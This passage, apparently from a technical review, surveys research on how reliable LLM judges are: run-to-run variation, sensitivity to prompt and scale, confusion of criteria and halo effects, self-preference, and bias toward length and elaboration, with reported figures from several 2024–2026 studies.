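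Zhu and Zhang also ran an open model on a private server, with software designed to give the same results whatever the batch size. Among well-formed replies, 98.7% of rankings matched when the server was quiet, but only 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. A busy server can therefore cause about as much instability as they saw at the commercial providers. They do not claim that server load is the cause there, since they could not observe those companies' servers.

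These results overstate how often an ordinary verdict would change. Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and a ranking counts as different if even two neighbours swap places. In the next-day test, the judge put the same solution first in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of the pairs kept their order. Those figures are a better guide for a developer who only wants to know which answer is best.

The solutions were also hard to separate. In an earlier experiment with four solutions per problem, the four were all right or all wrong in about 84% of problems. The judge estimated each solution's probability of being correct, and its estimates typically changed by only 0.007 when the researchers repeated the request. But the estimates for the two closest solutions to a problem typically differed by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so even this small change reordered them. The median rank correlation between the two runs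 was 0.40. In a simulation, taking 500 samples for each estimate raised the correlation only to 0.57, because repetition can't reliably order solutions that the judge rates as equal.

### Small changes in wording and layout

Some changes to a text or prompt should not affect the score. In the RAND study of judge reliability, Dev and colleagues altered the answers that four judges read by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, or by paraphrasing the text. They also submitted exact copies. The table gives the share of items that received the expected score, averaged over the judges.

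| Change to the answer | Student essays | Security threats | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 37.5% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Layout, average of three changes | 42.5% | 78.3% | 55.6% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout lower the judges' scores more than changes in wording, but the results on exact copies make this doubtful. On the essays, the judges scored even lower on exact copies than on texts with a new layout, so the layout can't explain the low scores. Compared with exact copies, a new layout lowered scores by about 13 points on other harmful content, while paraphrasing lowered them by about 26 points on security threats. With only about ten items per test, even these differences are uncertain.

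Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning as the first and tried both on ten of the tasks, with 20 votes per judge. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes to the instructions. They tested seven models at temperature zero with four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. To separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the texts, they used a model from educational testing:

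P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of a text, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which describes how sharply scores respond to quality, and its own thresholds βₖ, which set the quality needed for each score. Choi and colleagues then calculated how much estimated quality varied among texts that had received the same score. They counted a judge as consistent if the standard deviation of this spread across versions of the prompt was no more than 10% of its mean.

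No judge was acceptably reliable on every criterion. On SummEval, GPT-4o's figures were 5% to 6% for relevance, consistency and fluency, but 29% for coherence. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did well on coherence (6%) and badly on consistency (92%). Choi and colleagues report that larger models are steadier judges of text, which holds for most of their SummEval results. But on HelpSteer-2, a set of chatbot answers, the larger of two Qwen3 models was less steady on three of five criteria.

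More detailed instructions often helped. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue sounded, the detailed instructions lowered its figure from 28% to 10%, and asking it to reason before rating lowered the figure to 1%. But for GPT-4o-mini, the same two changes raised the figure from 11% to 21% and then to 47%.

This measure can also miss important changes, such as a new prompt lowering every score by one point. The same texts would still share a score, so the spread within each group would stay the same.

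### A different grading scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges give equivalent scores on different scales. Six judges scored the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The researchers converted all the scores to a common range and calculated the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when one set of scores is higher than another.

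Agreement across the three scales averaged about 0.95 for toxicity judgments but only 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.479 for the much smaller Mistral 7B. The judges ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement would probably have appeared even if they had used the same scale twice. That comparison wasn't made, so the effect of the scale alone is unknown.

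Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale because it brought judges closest to 12 human raters on a sample of 150 items. Agreement was 0.853, compared with 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. These differences are small. When they varied the temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 with no clear trend, a wider spread than the gap between the best and worst scales. On the 25 MT-Bench items, 0–10 did best. The results give a good reason not to mix scales within a project, but only weak evidence about which to choose.

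### Replacing the judge

Providers retire old models, so a long-running project may have to change its judge. Yagubyan's results show that repeated voting doesn't make two judges interchangeable. Even with 50 votes each, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini reached different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 tasks.

A newer or larger judge is not necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive MiniMax releases. Only two of their 18 tests between adjacent sizes or releases showed a reliable gain, both for the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. That step raised accuracy on LLMBar from 0.463 to 0.617 and also improved it on a sample of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.022 from one MiniMax release to the next. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model scored 0.769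 and the smallest 0.779.

Two judges with equal accuracy can give different verdicts. Suppose a new judge corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes in 1,000 comparisons and makes 40 new ones. Its accuracy is the same, but 80 verdicts have changed. If most of the new mistakes count against one system, that system may drop in the ranking even though its answers are the same.

The MiniMax comparison used models hosted on the company's own servers, so the serving system may have changed along with the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing neighbouring versions of models whose exact files the researchers fixed in advance.

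*ROSE* (2026), a metric for systems that turn questions into database queries, includes a policy for changing the judge model. The developers replace the default judge only if a candidate agrees better with expert labels on all four of their measures. The metric's name includes the judge model and its release month, as in "o3-2504", and old scores keep the old name. This naming prevents readers from confusing scores by different judges, but it doesn't make those scores comparable. To compare them, a developer has to save the old answers and have the new judge score them again.

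### How repeatability limits accuracy

Random variation limits how well a judge's scores can track quality. In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error, and a score's correlation with true quality can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Yagubyan estimated the reliability of a single score at 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, which limits their correlations with quality to 0.76 and 0.88. Averaging five scores would raise the first limit to 0.93 if the random errors are independent. Nearly all the answers in that study were good, so both limits would be higher for answers that varied more in quality.

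Consistent scoring makes close agreement with people possible but doesn't guarantee it. The two small judges that Tiwari tested repeated their scores almost perfectly but agreed poorly with people. On a 100-point scale, one of them, LLaMA-3-8B, scored answers an average of 23 points higher than the human raters did. Running it again would nearly always have returned the same inflated score, so only the comparison with human raters could reveal the error.

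## Does a judge measure the quality it was asked about?

A judge can score texts consistently but measure a different quality from the one named in its prompt. In 2024, for example, GPT-3.5 gave texts lower marks for factual content when their only fault was bad spelling. In 2026, judges of student essays showed no clear sign of blending criteria more than trained human raters do, but small models used as judges often gave the same verdict after a change to the text that should have altered it.

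### Scores that move together

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate SummEval's summaries on the four usual criteria. Its scores for one criterion sometimes correlated better with the experts' ratings of another criterion than with their ratings of the same one, as with fluency and relevance. Its scores for different criteria also mostly correlated with one another much more strongly than the experts' ratings did. GPT-4 agreed better with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.63 compared with GPT-3.5's 0.52, but seemed to confuse the criteria even more. Shen and colleagues had seen a possible sign of this confusion when GPT-4 gave GPT-2's error-filled summaries low scores for coherence.

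When a judge's fluency scores match experts' relevance ratings better than their fluency ratings, that alone is weak evidence that the judge isn't measuring fluency. The experts' fluency ratings cluster near 5, so even the scores of a judge that rated only fluency would correlate poorly with them. Those scores could match the more varied relevance ratings better if fluent summaries also tend to be relevant.

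High correlations between a judge's scores on different criteria can also arise because the qualities themselves tend to occur together. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many scores, to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chatbot benchmark. The scores for correctness, completeness and style each correlated at about 0.8 with a single factor, while those for safety and conciseness were almost unrelated to it. A judge with one general impression of each answer would produce this pattern, but so would a set of answers in which the correct ones also tend to be complete and well written. To tell which explanation is right, researchers have to change one quality and hold the others fixed.

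### Eighteen kinds of edit

Hu and colleagues did this with 1,000 texts, including summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. They defined 11 criteria after reading roughly 300 papers, then designed 18 kinds of edit, each intended to damage one quality without affecting unrelated ones. They used GPT-4 to make 14 kinds of edit, following examples they had written, and simple rules to make the other four.

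One of the summaries is about Josh, who wants to buy a tablet. In the misspelled version he "wantts to buy a tablet and doesn't kno" which brand to choose. The judge scores both versions from 1 to 5 for fluency, and then for consistency, which Hu and colleagues call faithfulness. The fluency score should fall. The consistency score should stay the same, because the misspelled version makes the same claims. For each edit and criterion c, the average fall over N texts is

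Δ = (1/N) Σ [score(xₖ, c) − score(xₖ′, c)]

where xₖ is an original text and xₖ′ is its edited version. If the edit damages the quality that c describes, Δ should be clearly above zero (the expected change). Otherwise it should be zero (the expected non-change).

GPT-3.5's fluency score fell by 3.27 points on average, as it should, but its consistency score also fell by 0.69. The table shows this edit and three others.

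| Edit | Fall in fluency | Fall in coherence | Fall in informativeness | Fall in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Statements that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.49 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| A sentence removed | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

GPT-3.5's scores changed too much after some edits and too little after others. When a text was edited to contradict its source, its fluency score fell by 2.80 points, even though the sentences were still grammatical. Reordering the sentences should have lowered the coherence score, and removing one should have lowered the informativeness score, but both scores hardly changed.

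Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a fifth of the data. It was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus, an open 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both and barely distinguished between the criteria.

The judges' scores were still correlated when the prompt left the criterion blank, so vague definitions don't explain the confusion. The judges seem to fall back on a general idea of good writing. Telling them to consider only the stated criterion produced small, inconsistent improvements.

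Forty human annotators compared edited texts with the originals. When they had detailed definitions, their pooled votes matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases. However, they saw both versions side by side and chose the better one or called them equal, while the judges scored each version separately from 1 to 5. A person who read only the misspelled summary might also have given it a lower consistency score, and the study can't show how much lower.

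### Judges that miss a change in meaning

Those three judges are now old. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on seven newer models, all small or inexpensive. The models judged whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" widens the claim, and removing "may" strengthens it. Either edit should therefore change the verdict, while changes to format, tone or clause order should not.

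Three annotators labelled every pair of sentences without knowing which one had been edited, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect. The researchers dropped two of the five kinds of harmless edit, both of which added words. The annotators could not agree on whether extra detail changed what a sentence claimed, so even people may disagree about which edits leave a quality unchanged.

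The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that overstated a claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the overstatements. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict 21.0% of the time, while strengthening a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", changed it 44.5% of the time.

The low figure partly reflects how the researchers set up the comparison. They asked each judge for a graded score and chose a cut-off at which at least 90% of the verdicts on harmless edits stayed the same. This cut-off ignores small differences in score, including some real ones. The judges still changed their verdict about six times as often on the edits that mattered as on the harmless ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Stronger models might detect more, but the test did not include any.

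Judges can also respond to qualities that their instructions leave out. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked four open models how well answers followed formatting instructions. A program had confirmed that both answers in each pair followed all the instructions, but one sounded more assertive, wordy or flattering. Judges that scored the answers separately gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases, which was easy to do because both deserved the top score. Judges that compared the answers directly had a "tie" option but chose it in only 2% to 7% of cases.

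### Predicting a verdict from the rubric alone

A judge's verdict should depend on the answer as well as the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested how well verdicts can be predicted without the answer. The researchers used HealthBench, a set of about 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that clinicians wrote for each case. Four small models wrote answers, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion alone.

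One verdict was much more common than the other, making up as much as 89% of the verdicts on one model's answers. The researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "met" and on "not met", so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model wrote the answers.

That result alone doesn't show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. An answer is more likely to miss a criterion that demands an exact starting dose than one that asks for clear language, so a classifier could also predict many of a perfect judge's verdicts. To address this problem, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further tests, in which they reversed either the answer or the criterion.

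Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it, so that the correct verdict changed from "met" to "not met". The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts on the 493 usable pairs with those of a judge that guesses "met" or "not met" with equal probability.

| Verdicts on the two answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on both | 37.7% | 25% |
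| Wrong on both | 17.8% | 25% |
| "Met" for both | 21.7% | 25% |
| "Not met" for both | 22.7% | 25% |

About 60% of these verdicts were right when counted individually, which is poor for a task in which the two answers are supposed to be opposites. Mistral-7B's answers may have caused some of the errors, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

In the reversal test, Mistral-7B rewrote 1,000 criteria to mean the opposite, while the answers stayed the same. The judge changed its verdict as expected on only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. It rated nearly all the others as meeting neither the original criterion nor its opposite (82.4% of Gemma's answers and 64.7% of Llama's).

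Those verdicts may be correct. If a criterion requires the answer to recommend a hospital visit and the reversed criterion requires it to advise against one, an answer that never mentions hospitals meets neither. The test with reversed answers is therefore better evidence of a fault. Both tests used a single judge with 7 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about current leading models.

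### Do people blend the criteria too?

Criteria overlap to some extent. A summary that is hard to read is also harder to check against its source, and a rater who dislikes a text may mark it down on everything. Mixing criteria is a fault peculiar to language models only if they do it more than people do, and that depends on which people they are compared with.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) made this comparison on SummEval, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure how closely each group's scores for one criterion agreed with its scores for another. The crowd workers' alpha was between 0.36 and 0.57 for every pair of criteria, which fits Fabbri and colleagues' suspicion about them. The experts' alpha was 0.52 for coherence and relevance and 0.43 for consistency and fluency, but slightly negative for the other four pairs. Two LLM judges had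 average alphas close to the experts' average, which is near zero, so they separated the criteria much more than the crowd did. However, they did not group the criteria as the experts did.

These figures are not directly comparable with Hu and colleagues' correlations, because alpha counts it as disagreement when one criterion is scored consistently higher than another. The experts scored consistency and fluency well above coherence. Two criteria can therefore have a negative alpha even if the same summaries tend to do well on both. The comparison between groups still shows that crowd workers' scores are a poor standard for deciding how far criteria naturally overlap.

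### Halo in essay scoring

Educational researchers call it *halo* when a rater's overall impression of a piece of work affects all of its separate scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured halo in 12 judges from four providers, including several versions of Claude. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any scores. The study covered 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's ENEM examination, with separate marks for five skills, and the rest were in English, from a public collection called ASAP.

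Good writers tend to do well on several skills, so correlated marks don't prove halo. Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model to predict each mark from the essay's quality, the rater's strictness and the skill's difficulty, then subtracted the predicted marks from the actual ones. Halo is the average correlation between skills in these differences. For example, if the Rasch model predicts 120 points for each of the five skills and a judge gives 160 for all of them, every difference is +40. A judge that often departs from the predictions in the same direction on all five skills has high halo.

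The judges' halo averaged 0.264 on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.148 for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. In this planned comparison the judges appeared to have more halo, but the two groups had marked different essays on different skills. Sunkavalli then had 11 judges mark the English essays on the same skills as the human raters. For each set, Sunkavalli fitted a single model to the judges' and human raters' marks together.

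| English essays | Judges' halo, range | Judges' halo, median | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The second comparison reversed the first result, but it is not good evidence that people have more halo either. The same human raters had values of only 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included no judges. Their values probably rose partly because 11 judges outnumber two people, so the predicted marks depend mostly on the judges' marks. A person who disagrees with the judges about an essay's overall quality will differ from the predictions on every skill, which counts as halo even if that person is right. Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the first result and treats the question as unresolved.

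The judges differed from people much more clearly in strictness. On the Portuguese essays, their average totals ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, on a scale of 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation barely reflected these differences. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on their human scores but failed on the scores from Amazon's Nova Lite.

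### Scoring each criterion separately

Developers can reduce halo by asking about one criterion at a time. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges score each skill in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. In a single call, a model generates each score with its earlier scores in context, which may push them in the same direction. Separate calls remove that influence, but a judge that favors long essays, for example, could still give them higher scores on every skill.

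Putting several criteria in one prompt can also change individual verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's verdicts on HealthBench criteria when it judged each one alone and when it judged up to ten together. The verdicts matched on 88.7% of the criteria, but every verdict matched on only 36% of the answers. The second figure is much lower mainly because each answer has many criteria. If each verdict independently had an 88.7% chance of matching, all of them would match on about 34% of answers with nine criteria. Random variation explains little of the disagreement between judging criteria alone and together, since repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

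The researchers also trained models to make their joint verdicts match their separate ones. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, this raised agreement between the two methods from 77.4% to 91.4% for Qwen3-8B. The training did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The separate verdicts can still be wrong.

When a benchmark reports one overall verdict, another check is to measure how much of that verdict the judge's rubric explains, as Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. If a large part is unexplained, something outside the rubric may have influenced the result.

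Scoring each criterion separately does not remove the mistakes that judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. On criteria that use an ordered scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, whether they scored one criterion at a time or a whole rubric at once. Separate scoring needs one request per criterion, but the cost rises by much less than the number of requests.

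## Do authorship, length and presentation earn undeserved credit?

Judges often favour their own answers, longer answers and answers that display citations. These preferences can be correct, because a strong model writes better answers than a weak one and a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. A judge is biased only if it gives such answers more credit than their quality earns, so a test of bias has to account for quality. When researchers account for it, most of the self-preference measured in older models turns out to be poor judgment on hard questions. A smaller effect remains, and a similar one appears in models from 2026.

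### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the chance that a judge prefers its own answer to a rival's as

P(own answer wins) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is how much better the judge's answer really is, b is the judge's bias towards its own text, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the two answers are equally good and b is 0.4, the judge picks its own answer 60% of the time. An unbiased judge whose answers are better by 0.4 also picks its own 60% of the time, so we can't identify bias from the win rate alone.

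To separate quality from bias, Chen and colleagues had three other models judge the same answers and treated their combined verdict as correct. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The three outside models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by their standard Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although the first two figures alone would suggest mild favouritism. The standard is imperfect, since it matched human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons in a check with other models' answers.

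### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Zheng and colleagues discussed models' tendency to favour their own output in 2023, calling it "self-enhancement" bias. A 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked a model's preference for its own news summaries to its ability to recognise them, and much later work builds on it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues reran that experiment and three later ones with a stricter test in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026).

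They start by splitting a judge's total bias into two parts:

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is actually better, and r is the average probability that the judge votes for itself on those questions. u is the same probability on the remaining questions, where its answer is worse. The first term is unearned credit, and the second is unrecognised merit.

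Suppose a judge has the better answer on 60 of 100 questions. It votes for itself with probability 0.9 on those 60 and 0.4 on the other 40. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The total bias is the difference, 0.10, so the judge gives itself 70% of the votes when it deserves 60%.

Random judging can produce unearned credit, which earlier studies treated as the sign of self-preference. A judge that chose at random would vote for its own worse answer half of the time. If its answer were worse on 40% of questions, its unearned credit would be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 without any self-preference. This matters because models often find it hard to judge answers to the questions they answer badly.

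Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. For each question on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, they replaced it with another model's wrong or inferior answer and had the judge compare that with the same rival answer. If the judge in the example votes for its own bad answers with probability 0.40 and for other models' bad answers with probability 0.36, only the difference of 0.04 can come from authorship.

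The table shows how this control affects five of the judges. AlpacaEval is a set of general requests, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
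| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured without the control, but about half of the tested combinations of judge and task still showed a statistically significant preference. The control's effect varied widely between judges. Qwen2.5-32B kept about half of its measured preference on AlpacaEval, while some judges favoured other models' bad answers over their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100%.

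The news summaries are the most striking case because they come from the experiment that made the claim well known. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each picked the worse summary less often when it was their own than when another model had written it. This evidence is weaker than it looks because GPT-5 labeled which summaries were worse, and each test had only 59 to 173 of them.

The control also changes which models appear biased. Chen and colleagues had found that small models favour themselves most, with an excess of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for the 14B version. They compared each model with a rival that had 70 billion parameters. A tiny judge that guesses would pick its own answer about half the time but deserve to win very rarely, so it would show a large excess without any favouritism. In Roytburg and colleagues' results on MMLU, the self-preference that remains after the control grows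 with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model.

Two answers that are both worse than a rival's may still differ in quality, particularly on open-ended tasks. To check whether this affected their results, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, or only those by models of similar ability, and the results held. The control may still subtract part of the preference it is meant to reveal. This would happen if some replacements came from the judge's own model family and the judge scores that family's style more highly.

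### Does a judge favour its model family?

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether judges favor answers from their own model family. Judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. No judge saw an answer it had written.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own family's answers by comparing the support that different judges gave the same answers. Yi's answers got 49.7% support from the Yi judge and 42.1% on average from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing each judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for the others gives a gap of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, but that gap mostly reflects quality, because Qwen's answers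 were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

Familiar wording may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, token by token, as text from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. This does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because text from the same family also shares other features.

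Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they had another model rewrite both answers in a common style, the excess credit Llama-3.1-8B gave its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

A preference for familiar text may still be deserved. Awuni and colleagues collected human verdicts on 400 pairs of answers, and controlling for these verdicts did not reduce the family effect. However, the two annotators agreed on only 266 of the pairs, so this check was noisy. The judges were also 2024 models that reversed more than half of their verdicts when the answers swapped places, far more than the best current judges do.

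### Eight newer judges on medical questions

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), which tested more recent models, found a larger effect. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

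All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the win rates and average ranks that Ansari and colleagues report.

| Judge | Average place it gives its own answers | Average place other judges give them | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | 2.22 |
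| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The differences don't fairly rank the judges by bias, because a judge can't move its own answer above first place. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer first almost every time, but the other judges already placed it second on average, so its difference could hardly have exceeded 1. GPT-5.6 Sol could have moved its answers up much further.

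Whether a judge appears to favor its own answers also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A researcher who looked only at the scores would have concluded that Terra is biased against itself.

The main weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol's ratings were compared with those of the other seven judges, not with physicians' ratings. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its own answers or the other judges underrate them. A model probably judges answers by the same standards it uses to write them, so it would prefer its own even without recognising them. This preference would be an error only if the model's standards were worse than a physician's. The result does show that a benchmark's ranking can depend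 heavily on which company's model is the judge.

### What a label does

Both of these studies used full written answers, which carry each model's style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the style by having models select story ingredients instead of writing text. Ten models each chose the 20 most useful ingredients for a single story from a list of 200, each one sentence long and describing something such as an event or a character. They repeated this 30 times. The selections were still recognisable, since a simple classifier could identify the model behind one 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

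The same ten models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average than the others. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave its own selections an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly.

Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points after allowing for how strict each judge was and how good each model's selections were. The average fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. Such a judge can appear to favour itself because it fails to mark down its own weak selections. The effect varied a lot between judges, and an average near zero doesn't rule out bias in individual ones.

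In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues labelled each selection as either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of their true source. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The "own" label raised scores compared with using no label, and the "other" label lowered them.

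In the medical study, by contrast, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues named the model that wrote each answer to 200 of the questions. One possible reason is that the label "your own" directly identifies the judge as the author, whereas a product name does so only if the model can identify itself by that name. The tasks also differed, since the medical judges could compare the content of eight full answers.

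These results suggest that judges respond both to familiar wording and to explicit claims of authorship. A developer can easily remove authorship labels, but the effect of familiar wording remains.

### Machine text against human text

Judges could also favour machine-written text in general. Two studies of summaries from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about this.

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine small models as judges, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The judges compared human-written summaries of about 100 words with machine summaries of similar length, and each pair was shown in both orders. They rarely chose the human summary. Nearly all favoured the machine summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one.

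The study collected no human ratings, so the judges may have been right. Half of the summaries came from the CNN and Daily Mail collection that SummEval also used, and in SummEval experts rated the human-written reference summaries below BART's.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) used five much stronger judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as well as human raters. The material included very long documents and European legal texts in 24 languages. The results excluded each model's verdicts on its own summaries. The judges ranked the human summary above a given model's summary in 70% to 95% of cases, and the human raters did so in 66% to 90%. Both groups found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but the human raters found the summaries by GPT and Claude more coherent.

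The second study is better evidence about current judges, because its human ratings show that the preference for human summaries was deserved. Fang and colleagues could still be right about small judges, since the two studies used different judges and different human summaries, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

### Longer answers

Length, like authorship, may earn an answer undeserved credit, but the evidence seems to have changed since 2023. According to Norman and colleagues, studies then attributed 20% to 40% of the variance in verdicts to such effects. In their own test, they measured the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The highest correlation among the 21 judges was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. With 2,391 comparisons, the sampling error is about 0.02, so the differences between judges are not meaningful.

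Norman and colleagues caution that they used one prompt and one way of measuring length. A correlation between length and a judge's preferences also has to be compared with the correlation for people. If people tend to prefer the longer of two MT-Bench answers, a judge that follows quality should show a positive correlation too, and a correlation of zero would mean that it favors longer answers too little.

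Large effects still appear in other tests. In the medical study, an answer twice as long as another ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after allowing for the question, the judge, the author and the order of the answers. But completeness was one of the five criteria, and a longer answer can cover more, so some of that advantage was probably deserved.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* held content constant by building answers from lists of true and false statements, then adding uninformative but authoritative-sounding clauses to some of them. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair with equal content, although it had shown almost no length effect in Norman and colleagues' test. The model also marked answers down for obvious padding. Because it rewards some extra words and penalises others, a correlation between its judgments and total length could miss the bias entirely.

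The bias was strong in several cheap judges and small or absent in most of the leading ones. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the five best answers out of 30, it found only half of the actual best, and correcting for elaboration raised this to 82%. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 found all of them without correction, though the researchers tested Opus on only one set of answers and GPT-5.1 on only three.

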